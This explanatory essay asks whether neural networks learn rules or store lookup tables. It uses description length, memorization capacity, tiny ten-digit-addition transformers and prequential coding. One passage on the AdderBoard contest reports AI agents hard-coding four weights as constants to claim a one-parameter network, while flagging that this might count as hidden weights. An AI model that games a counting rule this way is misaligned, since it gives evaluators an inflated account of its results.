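# What compression and parameter efficiency reveal about whether neural networks learn algorithms

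## What is the difference between learning a rule and storing a table?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, and training adjusts them until the network's answers match a set of examples. A network that answers correctly after training may be applying a general method, drawing on something like a list of stored answers, or combining a short list with a method, and the answers alone often do not show which. The difference matters in practice because only a method can carry over to questions whose answers were not stored.

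A table grows with the number of questions it covers and a rule does not, so the amount of information in a network is evidence about whether it has stored a table or learned a rule. Researchers have measured that information by counting a network's parameters, by compressing them, by training a smaller network to do the same work, and by looking for the smallest change that installs a new behaviour.

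### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and keeps the remainder after division by 113. For example, 110 and 5 make 115, which leaves a remainder of 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to write out in full.

A table stores a separate entry for each input it can answer. For addition modulo 113, each entry takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to pick out one of 113 possible answers, so the full table of 12,769 entries takes roughly 87,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A rule, or algorithm, has a fixed size and computes the right output even for inputs it has never stored. In Python, the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character. Changing the modulus to 1,000,003 adds four characters to the rule but increases the table to about a trillion entries.

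Most people do arithmetic with a hybrid of small tables and general steps. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives children's multiplication tables as an everyday example of a lookup table. A child knows the single-digit products by heart and works out the rest with a written procedure. Several hybrids of this kind can also do addition modulo 113.

| Mechanism | Stored answers | Size of the stored part |
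|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 12,769 | about 87,000 bits |
| Table that exploits a + b = b + a | 6,441 | about 44,000 bits |
| Ordinary addition, then a table of remainders | 225 | about 1,500 bits |
| Single-digit sums with carrying, then subtraction of 113 if needed | 100 | about 425 bits |
| The rule `(a+b)%113` | none | none (72 bits of program) |

The hybrids also need some program text for their general steps, which the last column leaves out.

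### What training does

In a simple network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers called weights, adds offsets, and applies a simple function such as "replace negative values with zero" before passing the result on. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters. It then repeatedly computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't specify whether the network should learn a rule or store a table.

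In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 60 per cent of the pairs from the task above and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the withheld ones. It got nearly all the pairs right only much later, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. In the early phase the network was memorizing, meaning that it fitted particular examples by storing information that did not help with others.

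### Counting the bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, although for small objects that constant can dominate the result. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any program that produces an object gives an upper bound on its complexity, but a shorter program may exist. Most objects have no short program. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

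To apply this idea to learning, imagine a sender and a receiver who both hold the same list of inputs. The sender wants to transmit the correct outputs, or labels. One way is to send a model first and then whatever the model gets wrong. The cost is the two-part code

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model M and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed for the data D once the receiver has the model. If the model gives probabilities, each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that spreads its bets evenly over 113 answers pays 6.8 bits per label, one that gives the right answer a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one that is certain and right pays nothing. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) prefers the model with the smallest total. Freeborn's condition for genuine compression is that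 the total should come out below L(D), the cost of listing the labels with no model.

Freeborn's training set had about 7,660 pairs, and listing their labels takes about 52,000 bits. A sender who transmits a table of those pairs needs no further bits for the data, but the table takes 52,000 bits, so using it only moves the bits from the data to the model. Each additional pair adds 6.8 bits to the table, while the rule takes 72 bits however many pairs there are.

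The code can also handle the exceptions found in real data. Suppose that one label in a hundred is a misprint. The sender can transmit the rule plus a list of 77 corrections, each taking about 20 bits for the position and the wrong label, and the total is still around 1,600 bits. The list is memorization in the strict sense, but it leaves the rule unchanged. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of research on the subject, gives the example of a learner that stores the penguin as a special case, which can leave its general idea of birds intact.

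### Why correct answers are not enough

A complete table and the rule agree on all 12,769 pairs, so testing on those pairs cannot distinguish them. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* says that a network holding a memorized table and one running the general procedure compute the same function on a finite domain, but by different mechanisms, and that most people would want to say they had learned different programs.

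Testing a network on pairs withheld from training helps distinguish a rule from a table, since a table of the training pairs has no entries for the withheld ones. But this works only if the experimenter knows exactly what the network was trained on. If a language model was trained on a large part of the internet, a supposedly new question may have a near copy in the data. And a large enough table could pass any finite test.

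Philosophers faced the same difficulty with machines that converse. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. Such a table is finite and would pass any test of conversation within that length. The remaining objection is that each additional character multiplies the number of possible conversations, so the table grows exponentially and soon becomes too large to fit inside the observed universe. A machine of ordinary size that passes the same test must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies in such a table.

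Researchers can also look inside a network directly. Freeborn broke the modular-addition network's scores into frequencies and found them concentrated on a few, as expected if the output depended on the sum a + b. An arbitrary table would have spread them across many frequencies. This is good evidence, but getting it required knowing in advance what addition should look like, whereas an investigator can use size without first guessing the rule.

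### Parameters, weights and functions

"Size" has at least three meanings here, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. The simplest is the number of parameters. Based on its published dimensions, Freeborn's network has roughly 425,000. At the usual 32 bits each, they take up over 13 million bits, about 150 times as many as the complete table. The network therefore has ample room to store a table. Training doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number can't show whether the network has switched from one kind of solution to another.

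The number of bits needed to describe the trained weights can be far lower. Removing a neuron that never becomes active doesn't change any output, and many weights may need only one or two decimal places of precision. This number does depend on what the network has learned.

The last measure is the complexity of the function, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of how the network computes them. By this measure the complete table and the rule are equal, because they are the same function. A one-line program can generate the complete table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, and the figure of 87,000 bits holds only for a code that lists entries one by one. An ideal compressor would shrink the table to the rule, but practical compressors, which exploit repeated patterns or low precision, would very likely miss it.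 A measured size therefore depends on the code used, and the choice of code makes little difference only when the table's answers are truly arbitrary.

This distinction is central to the discussion beneath *Deep learning as program synthesis*. One commenter suggested that the essay's claims about simple programs were really about simple functions. The author replied that training acts on an "effective program" that lies between the parameters and the function, since two settings of the weights can compute the same function on every input and still change differently under further training.

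The difference is visible in networks that draw an image by assigning a colour to each pixel position. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2025) with two such networks that draw almost the same butterfly. People evolved one by hand-picking images on the website Picbreeder, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment described above). The patterns inside the evolved network are simple and mostly symmetrical, like the butterfly, while those inside the trained network are irregular and don't follow its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the irregular kind "fractured".

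### Between table and rule

Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, tested whether a system that could only memorize would generalize. The task was to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, in images of 784 black or white pixels. A single table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, nearly all of them empty after 60,000 training examples. Chatterjee instead used five layers of 1,024 small tables each, followed by a final table for the answer. Each table took as input a few outputs chosen at random from the layer below. For each pattern of inputs, it counted how often each label occurred in training and output the more frequent one. Training used no gradient descent or search.

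With eight inputs per table, the system reached 87 per cent accuracy on new images, where guessing gives 50. The number of inputs per table, k, worked as a dial between generalization and memorization, as Chatterjee's results show:

| Inputs per table (k) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
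| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

At k = 12, the same design could fit most of a set of random labels and still generalize when the labels were real. Its accuracy was well below the 98 per cent of a standard image network, and it reached only 63 per cent on a harder set of colour photographs. Still, the result shows that a system made of tables can generalize. The small tables force many images to share each entry, which a single giant table does not do.

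Naive bit-counting also works poorly for this experiment. The tables at k = 12 hold about 21 million bits when written out row by row, while the training labels hold 60,000, so a two-part code that lists the tables saves nothing. But a system that is right nine times in ten can encode the labels of new images in about half a bit each. Prequential coding, which sends labels one at a time using predictions learned from the earlier ones, can achieve this kind of saving. Failure to compress under one code is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned nothing general.

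Networks with only noise to learn do not behave quite like tables either. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes brute-force memorization as fitting that makes no use of patterns shared between examples. A network that memorized this way should need to see an example the same number of times before retaining it, however many unrelated examples were in the training set. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave image networks random labels and found that the number fell as the training set grew, levelling off at about 35 for random labels and 10 for true ones. The cause is unknown. Twenty of these networks, trained from different random starting points, agreed on the training images but disagreed confidently on new ones, so they had not learned a common rule.

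Freeborn uses the spectrum to define understanding. On this account, a system understands a property of its target when it contains a model that tracks the property without memorizing it, and can derive predictions from that model through a stable connection to the target. Memorization is the limiting case of zero compression, in which the model's length grows with the dataset rather than with the complexity of the underlying pattern. Compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. An image classifier that relies on the background of a photograph has compressed its training data, but the pattern it learned fails when the background changes. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, which checks whether predictions hold after changes to features that should not matter. A system understands more when it compresses stable structure further and its predictions hold under a wider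 range of changes.

### Compact programs or many heuristics

Researchers disagree about where on this spectrum trained networks usually fall. *Deep learning as program synthesis* sets out the more optimistic view, that training succeeds because it amounts to a workable search for simple programs built up from small reusable steps. Its author describes this view as widespread at leading AI companies. The ideal version of this search is a learner Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which considers every program that fits the data and favours the short ones, but it is impossible to run. Part of the evidence that networks do something similar comes from looking inside them. In the modular-addition case, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a dog-head detector takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues,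 and the network reuses its edge detectors for many kinds of object. Another argument starts from the fact that the same network that generalizes from real labels can also fit random ones. On this view, the difference is that only the real labels have a short program to find.

The essay acknowledges that its examples show that networks can learn compact programs but not how often they do. It also acknowledges that clean cases are rare and that nobody has precisely defined a program for a system whose parameters vary continuously. It responds to the objection that most networks look messy inside by pointing out that a games console's processor would also look messy to a neuroscientist with a voltage probe. That is fair, but if a mess may always be a program that nobody has decoded, inspection cannot refute the view that networks learn programs, and the case for it has to depend more on other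 evidence.

The rival view is that networks accumulate many narrow tricks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They swapped internal signals between problems to find which parts of each model affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to keep most of the performance, and 91 per cent of the important neurons matched a simple description. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. The combined effect of many such neurons gives 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026)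 tests how well heuristics and the correct comparison rule each account for a model's behaviour when it compares quantities.

It is an open question how far this generalizes. The arithmetic results concern models from 2024 and earlier that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, accepts that earlier models often relied on misleading heuristics but denies that today's models rely purely on them. It cites networks that learned to turn statements into questions using a shortcut based on word order, and later networks that learned the correct grammatical structure from the same data when trained with a different objective.

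The view that a network learns a bag of heuristics and the view that it learns a compact program differ most clearly in how much the network must add to handle larger numbers. A bag of heuristics is smaller than a complete table but larger than a rule, and one that covers numbers up to a thousand needs more heuristics to reach a million. A network that had found the compact program would need almost nothing extra.

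## When is a network too small to be a lookup table?

A network that correctly answers more questions than it has room to store answers for must be doing something other than looking them up. Levesque used addition to make this argument in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a person answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to respond with the total.

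Mittal (2023) describes three books that a person could use to add twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The reader turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues until they reach the page with the total. This takes no knowledge of addition, but the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Book B has a small table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns. Book C has a table of 10²⁰ entries, one for the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The reader uses these sums to add up the list, in effect doing arithmetic in base ten billion.

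Levesque holds that anyone who memorized Book B or Book C would have learned to add, because a few more pages would adapt either book to other lists of numbers. The argument from size rules out Book A, which is a table, but not Books B and C, which are hybrids.

### The smallest possible table

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the argument into a bound that applies to any program of known length. It counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and answers by searching through them. The representations may be compressed. Suppose the table has T entries, counting questions and answers separately, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times. If the program gives that entry a codeword of ℓᵢ bits, the table takes

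L = Σ nᵢℓᵢ

bits. The codewords can't all be short. For the program to tell where one ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1. A one-bit codeword uses up half of this budget, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. Minimizing L within the budget gives ℓᵢ = log₂(T/nᵢ), so the smallest table takes

L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(T/nᵢ)

bits. If all the entries are different, this is simply T log₂ T.

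The minimum length L_min grows with the number of questions, so an observer who knows a program's length can keep asking questions until L_min exceeds it. If the program answers them all correctly, it isn't a lookup table. For a program of a million bits, about 31,400 questions are enough if all the questions and answers are different.

When the answers are more varied, it takes fewer questions to show that a network is too small to be a lookup table. A table of 1,000 questions with 1,000 different answers takes at least 22,000 bits, while one with half "yes" and half "no" answers takes at least 13,000.

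The bound holds regardless of the program's training data, unlike a test on withheld examples. If the answers don't fit in the program, it could not pass by storing them, even if its builder had the test questions in advance.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The author replied that the two behave differently, because a finite table must fail on some inputs when there are more possible inputs than entries. Another reader pointed out that a program could scramble each question into an address and look up the answer there without storing the question, which would make the number of distinct answers a safer bound. The author agreed that this is the relevant number for ruling out tables anywhere inside a program. That test is much weaker for a network that writes its answer one digit at a time, because it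 chooses among only ten outputs at each step.

### How much a network can store

Applying the bound to a network requires knowing how many bits the network can hold. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits in each gives an upper limit, but training may use only part of that space. The network's capacity is the amount that training can fill.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training language models on random data. They drew each token (a unit of text) at random from a fixed vocabulary, independently of the others. A dataset of N sequences, each of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, then contains N × S × log₂ V bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same data using the model's predictions. The difference is the number of bits the model has stored, because random data has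 no pattern to learn. As the dataset grows, this number rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

GPT-type models plateaued at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used almost none of the extra precision for storage. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23, depending on depth, width and precision.

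Other researchers have reported lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on facts about invented people, counted what the models could recall, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in the small models they used to study grokking. These experiments differ in what the networks had to store, how they were built and trained, and what counted as stored. Capacity therefore depends on the training method and the type of data as well as the network, so no single figure holds for all networks.

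The capacity measured by training a network does not limit what someone could put into its weights by other means. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorize N labels with roughly √N parameters if the inputs are far enough apart. A million labels would then need only about a thousand parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to store about a thousand bits. A small number of parameters therefore rules out a lookup table only if each parameter has limited precision. The safest figure for ruling one out is the total number of bits the weights can store, while measured capacity indicates how much ordinary training is likely to store.

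Many networks are too large for the argument to work. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Freeborn's modular-addition network could store its complete table 17 times over. At the same rate, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. The sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers take only 1.4 billion bits, so the model's size alone can't show that it computes them. The sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers would take about 21 trillion bits, far more than the model could store.

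### Ten-digit addition in 62 parameters

The argument works best for a tiny network that can receive an enormous number of different inputs. AdderBoard, a public contest run by the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, supplies such networks. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The test has 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, such as the longest possible carries. The network must produce the sum one digit at a time, using each digit as input for the next. The code that runs it must be general enough to run any other transformer.

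The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave the same prompt to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which produced networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several entrants then found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but later designs stayed accurate with fewer. The April 2026 leaderboard listed a trained network of 62 parameters and one of 10 parameters with weights set by hand, both with perfect scores. Outside that list, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) described a trained network of 57 parameters in March, and *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set one of 5 in October. Both got all 10,010 test sums right.

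There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. Their sums run from 0 to 19,999,999,998, so each answer takes about 34 bits. The table below compares the 62-parameter network with lookup tables it might contain.

| Contents | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers | 3,400,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| The 10,010 test questions and answers, optimally coded | 286,000 |
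| Sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers | 76,000 |
| 62 parameters at 32 bits each | 2,000 |
| Sums of all pairs of single digits | 425 |
| 62 parameters at 3.6 bits each | 220 |

At full precision, the parameters have room for the answers to 58 sums. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, they have room for six. Neither is enough for the complete table, so the disagreement about capacity doesn't matter here. The contest generates its test pairs from a published random seed, so an entrant could train on them, but the network is too small to have memorized the test. By the bound above, even 125 correct sums are too many for a 2,000-bit table. But a table of single-digit sums would fit if training could use the full precision of the weights.

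Zarechnev explains how the 57-parameter network can add with so few parameters. The network reads both numbers units first, as people do when adding on paper. It represents each digit as a point on an arc of a circle, with neighbouring digits 7.7 degrees apart. Three parameters (the radius, the starting angle and the spacing) fix all ten points. A formula with no trained parameters gives each place in the number a second set of coordinates. The units digits of both numbers share one set, the tens digits share another, and so on.

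The network uses these shared coordinates to line up the columns. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from elsewhere in the input, uses only the place coordinates. Before the network writes the tens digit, attention picks out the two tens digits and averages their points on the arc. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, a guide to an earlier version of the network, explains that one coordinate rises steadily along the arc, so the average of two digits' points indicates the digits' sum. Two further units detect carries by registering whether a sum has reached ten. When Zarechnev cut these two units to one, the network got only 60 per cent of digits right. Finally, the network compares the result with the ten points on the arc and writes the digit that matches best.

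Carries are difficult because a single carry can pass through many columns. Zarechnev says that a single-layer network must compute carries by looking ahead at the input digits, as some electronic adders do, but also reports that the 57-parameter version passes them along through the digits it has already written. This account therefore explains alignment and digit sums more clearly than carrying. The earlier *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) also found that a one-layer transformer handled the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for different positions.

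### What a small size leaves open

The bound doesn't show which method a network uses. A network that looks up single-digit sums and one that adds points on an arc could be the same size and give the same answers. Levesque would say both can add, but we would have to examine their weights to tell them apart.

It also doesn't show that the method is fully correct. A carry travels a long way only if it meets a run of columns whose digits sum to exactly nine, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. Such runs are rare in random numbers, so a network that could follow a carry across two of these columns but not three would still get about 99.7 per cent of random sums right, which is enough to qualify for AdderBoard. Requiring a perfect score on the 10,000 random pairs would expose that fault, since about 30 of them contain a longer run. But a network that failed only on runs of more than five columns would probably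 get every random pair right, and only the edge cases would reveal the fault. Long carries are also rare in random training data, so Zarechnev had to make 80 per cent of the early training examples heavy in carries before the network learned reliably. With that mix, an earlier 74-parameter version succeeded from all three random starting points tried, compared with about one in ten for a similar network under the old method.

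A method can be correct for every ten-digit sum and still fail on eleven digits. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's design lines up the columns with a position signal that repeats every eleven places, the distance between matching digits in its input format. With longer numbers, the signal would pair the wrong digits until someone changed the period. That change is small, like the extra pages in Levesque's Book B, but the network can't make it on its own.

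Finally, a network could follow the right rule except on a few inputs. Identifying one pair of ten-digit numbers takes about 66 bits, and specifying a wrong answer takes another 34. An exception therefore takes about 100 bits to store, or just over three 32-bit parameters, and a randomly chosen test pair would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching it.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves how serious this problem can be. It examines how many examples are needed to certify that a network computes exactly the intended function. A certificate for a given class of candidate networks is a set of examples such that any candidate that gets them all right is also right on every other input.

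Their sharpest result concerns circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level. Suppose such a circuit can compute a function with s gates in at least two layers. If the candidates may have s + 1 gates, the smallest certificate for that function contains all 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of input bits. The proof uses the extra gate to detect one input and force the wrong answer there. Doing this for each input gives 2ⁿ faulty circuits, each wrong on a different input, so each test example can rule out only one of them. Some of these functions have certificates of manageable size when the candidates are limited to s gates.

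A similar result holds for a type of transformer. One extra attention head in the last layer and six extra coordinates in the network's internal representation make certification exponentially hard. Allowing a modest number of mistakes doesn't make it much easier. Testing becomes feasible if a fixed error rate is allowed, but an error rate of one per cent on ten-digit sums still means 10¹⁸ wrong answers.

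These are worst-case results about the networks that exist within a class, and training might rarely produce the faulty ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested this by training 150 transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two ten-bit numbers was correct. They supplied the intermediate sums and carries during training and checked each network on thousands of pairs of numbers. Ten of the networks still made mistakes on a held-out test of about 3.1 million examples, with a median of five mistakes. No two failed on the same example, so training can produce rare, scattered errors that nobody planted. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten networks, but random testing would need 3,010,601 examples for a 95 per cent chance of doing so. With twelve-bit numbers, 44 of 150 networks made mistakes.

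A limit on size would help with certification if it left no room in the network to store exceptions. Setting such a limit requires knowing the smallest size at which the task is possible, which is hard to establish. AdderBoard's records have kept falling, and each one gives only an upper bound on that size.

### What counts as a parameter

The records also depend on which parameters the contest counts. AdderBoard counts each distinct trained or hand-set number once, however many times the network uses it, and leaves out fixed position signals. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by the designer of a hand-set network listed at 36 parameters, reports several counts for that network. Counting every non-zero weight gives 95. Leaving out the parts that merely copy a value gives 36, and reusing some of the digit values brings the count to 28. The designer estimates that further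 changes to the architecture and the counting could reduce it to about 12.

That network also relies on numerical precision. Its attention weights each digit by its power of ten and computes the whole sum as a single number, without carrying. The network then extracts the digits from that number one at a time. This requires at least eleven decimal digits of precision, and 32-bit arithmetic provides only about seven, so the network uses 64-bit arithmetic. Its 36 parameters therefore take up as much space as 72 32-bit parameters.

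The five-parameter network of October 2026 builds even more of the computation into its architecture. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, part of a system of AI agents that Santhanalakshmi Ganesan had built for research problems, designed the network in eight minutes and chose its weights without training. One of its two attention heads averages the two digits in the current column. The other computes, up to a constant factor, the sum of the two digits in the previous column minus the answer digit already written there. That difference is 9 or 10 if the previous column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't.

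To add 47 + 85, the network starts with the units column, where 7 + 5 = 12. It places the ten digits evenly around a circle, so 12 lands on the same point as 2, and it writes 2. In the next column, the second head subtracts that 2 from 12 and gets 10, which signals a carry. The tens digits and the carry make 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the network writes 3. The second head then subtracts that 3 from 4 + 8 and gets 9, which also signals a carry, so the network writes 1, giving 132.

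The five parameters are the spacing of the digits around the circle, the sharpness of the attention, the threshold for a carry, the sharpness of that threshold, and a factor of two that turns an average into a sum. The rest of the method is built into the architecture. The circle drops the tens automatically and the position signal lines up the columns, and the spacing is the only parameter they require.

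In the next session, agents working on the same task reported a network with one parameter. They had written four of its five weights into the program as constants. The network still added correctly because its calculation had not changed. The agents warned that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights. Under Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's stricter rule, which counts any constant that acts as a weight, the network still has five parameters. *TinyAdder*, a hand-set network of nine parameters, also reuses values aggressively, which its author admits is "pushing the rules".

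A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm has stricter rules. According to *About the Addition Competition*, Paradigm counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trained parameters, and checks entries for hard-coded tables. The check is necessary because an entry can be a file of up to one megabyte, and the answers to a test of 10,010 sums would fit in about 43 kilobytes. A network with very few parameters could therefore pass by looking up the answers in a table in its code.

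A sound size argument has to count the code as well as the weights. Even then, a short, honest entry is too small to be a table. If the code for the 62-parameter network took four kilobytes, the total would be about 34,000 bits, and about 1,500 correct sums would rule out a table. But counting the code greatly changes the comparison between small networks. The weights of the five-parameter network take up only 160 bits at 32-bit precision, so almost all of its description would be code.

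## How can the description length of a trained network be measured?

To measure how much of its storage space a trained network has used, researchers need a description shorter than the full list of its weights. They can compress the weights, count the bits of training data needed to recreate the network, or determine how much precision the weights need. Two of the most recent measures rank a network that memorizes and one that learns a rule in opposite orders, so it matters what each measure counts.

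### Compressing the weights

The simplest method is to save the weights to a file and compress it. The combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor is an upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* on small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 113. The size of the compressed file hardly changed during training, even as the networks went from memorizing to generalizing. Much of what the weights hold is noise from random initialization and random choices during training, and this noise accounts for most of the compressed file's size because it can't be compressed.

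No general procedure can tell which information in a file is random. DeMoss and colleagues instead used the loss to decide which details matter. A JPEG file leaves out fine detail that the eye barely notices, and their method leaves out detail in the weights that the loss barely registers. The study of how few bits are enough when some error is allowed is called rate-distortion theory. Here the error is the change in the training loss L, and the aim is to find the simplest weights θ̂ that satisfy

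|L(θ̂) − L(θ)| < ε,

where θ is the original set of weights and ε is the tolerance. DeMoss and colleagues call this coarse-graining, and it works as follows:

1. Replace each grid of weights with a product of thinner grids, known as a low-rank approximation. A grid of 128 by 512 holds 65,536 numbers, while an approximation of rank 10 needs only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of some step size.
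3. Measure the loss, and reject the result if it has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress what is left with the standard program bzip2 and record the size.

A search procedure repeats these steps with different approximations and step sizes, and keeps the smallest file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from plain compression, small enough to reveal a rise and fall in complexity during grokking. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large and missed the pattern in some tasks.

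The final size is an upper bound on the description length of the simplified copy, not of the original network. It also depends on the tolerance ε. An exception that affects one training example in ten thousand barely changes the average loss, so coarse-graining may delete it. One way to choose ε, following the MDL principle, is to take the value that minimizes the total description length.

### Sending the labels instead

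Prequential coding avoids describing the weights at all. Alice and Bob have the same inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including its random seed. Only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions and sends it to Bob, and both of them train their copies on it. She encodes the second label using the updated network, and so on. By the end, Bob has all the labels. He has also carried out every training step, so he has an exact copy of Alice's trained network. The total cost is

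L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label yᵢ for input xᵢ after training on the first i − 1 labels. In practice, researchers usually send the labels in blocks and retrain after each block.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this code to show that image networks compress their training labels despite having many parameters. They compared several codes on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table shows how many thousands of bits each code needs to send all the labels.

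| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| List of labels, with no model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after practical compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights sent with deliberately limited precision (variational code) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code used about 0.07 bits per MNIST label, compared with 3.3 bits in a plain list. Sending the weights, either as 32-bit numbers or compressed with practical methods, took more bits than sending the labels directly, even though the networks classified new images well. These descriptions were long because the code was inefficient, as it was with Chatterjee's tables.

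A weakness of the prequential code is that it needs many bits to encode the early labels. One CIFAR-10 network predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall below that of a plain list of the labels until 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced the number of bits needed for the early labels by switching between models as the data accumulated.

### Regret and excess description length

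The prequential code describes the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract what the labels would cost once training is over. They can do this with the labels the network trained on or with fresh ones, and the choice gives two different measures:

regret = L_preq − n × L_train

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

Let n be the number of training labels, L_train the final network's average loss per training label, and L_test its average loss per new label from the same source. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes regret as a measure of a network's complexity. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) introduces excess description length (EDL) to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning.

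Suppose Alice sends ten labels, each from one of four equally likely classes. A memorizer cannot predict a new label, so each one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the total is 20. A rule learner needs 2 bits for each of the first three labels, then works out the rule and needs no bits for the other seven, so its total is 6. After training, both can reproduce the ten training labels with no further bits, but only the rule learner can predict new ones. The table also includes a network that knew the rule from the start.

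| Learner | L_preq | Ten training labels, after training | Ten fresh labels, after training | Regret | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rule learner | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Already knew the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memorizer has the higher regret and the rule learner has the higher EDL. Regret counts everything the network absorbed from the labels, while EDL counts only what helps with fresh labels. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

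regret − EDL = n × (L_test − L_train).

The difference is therefore the generalization gap (how much worse the network does on fresh data than on its training data) summed over n examples. This sum is 20 bits for the memorizer and zero for the rule learner.

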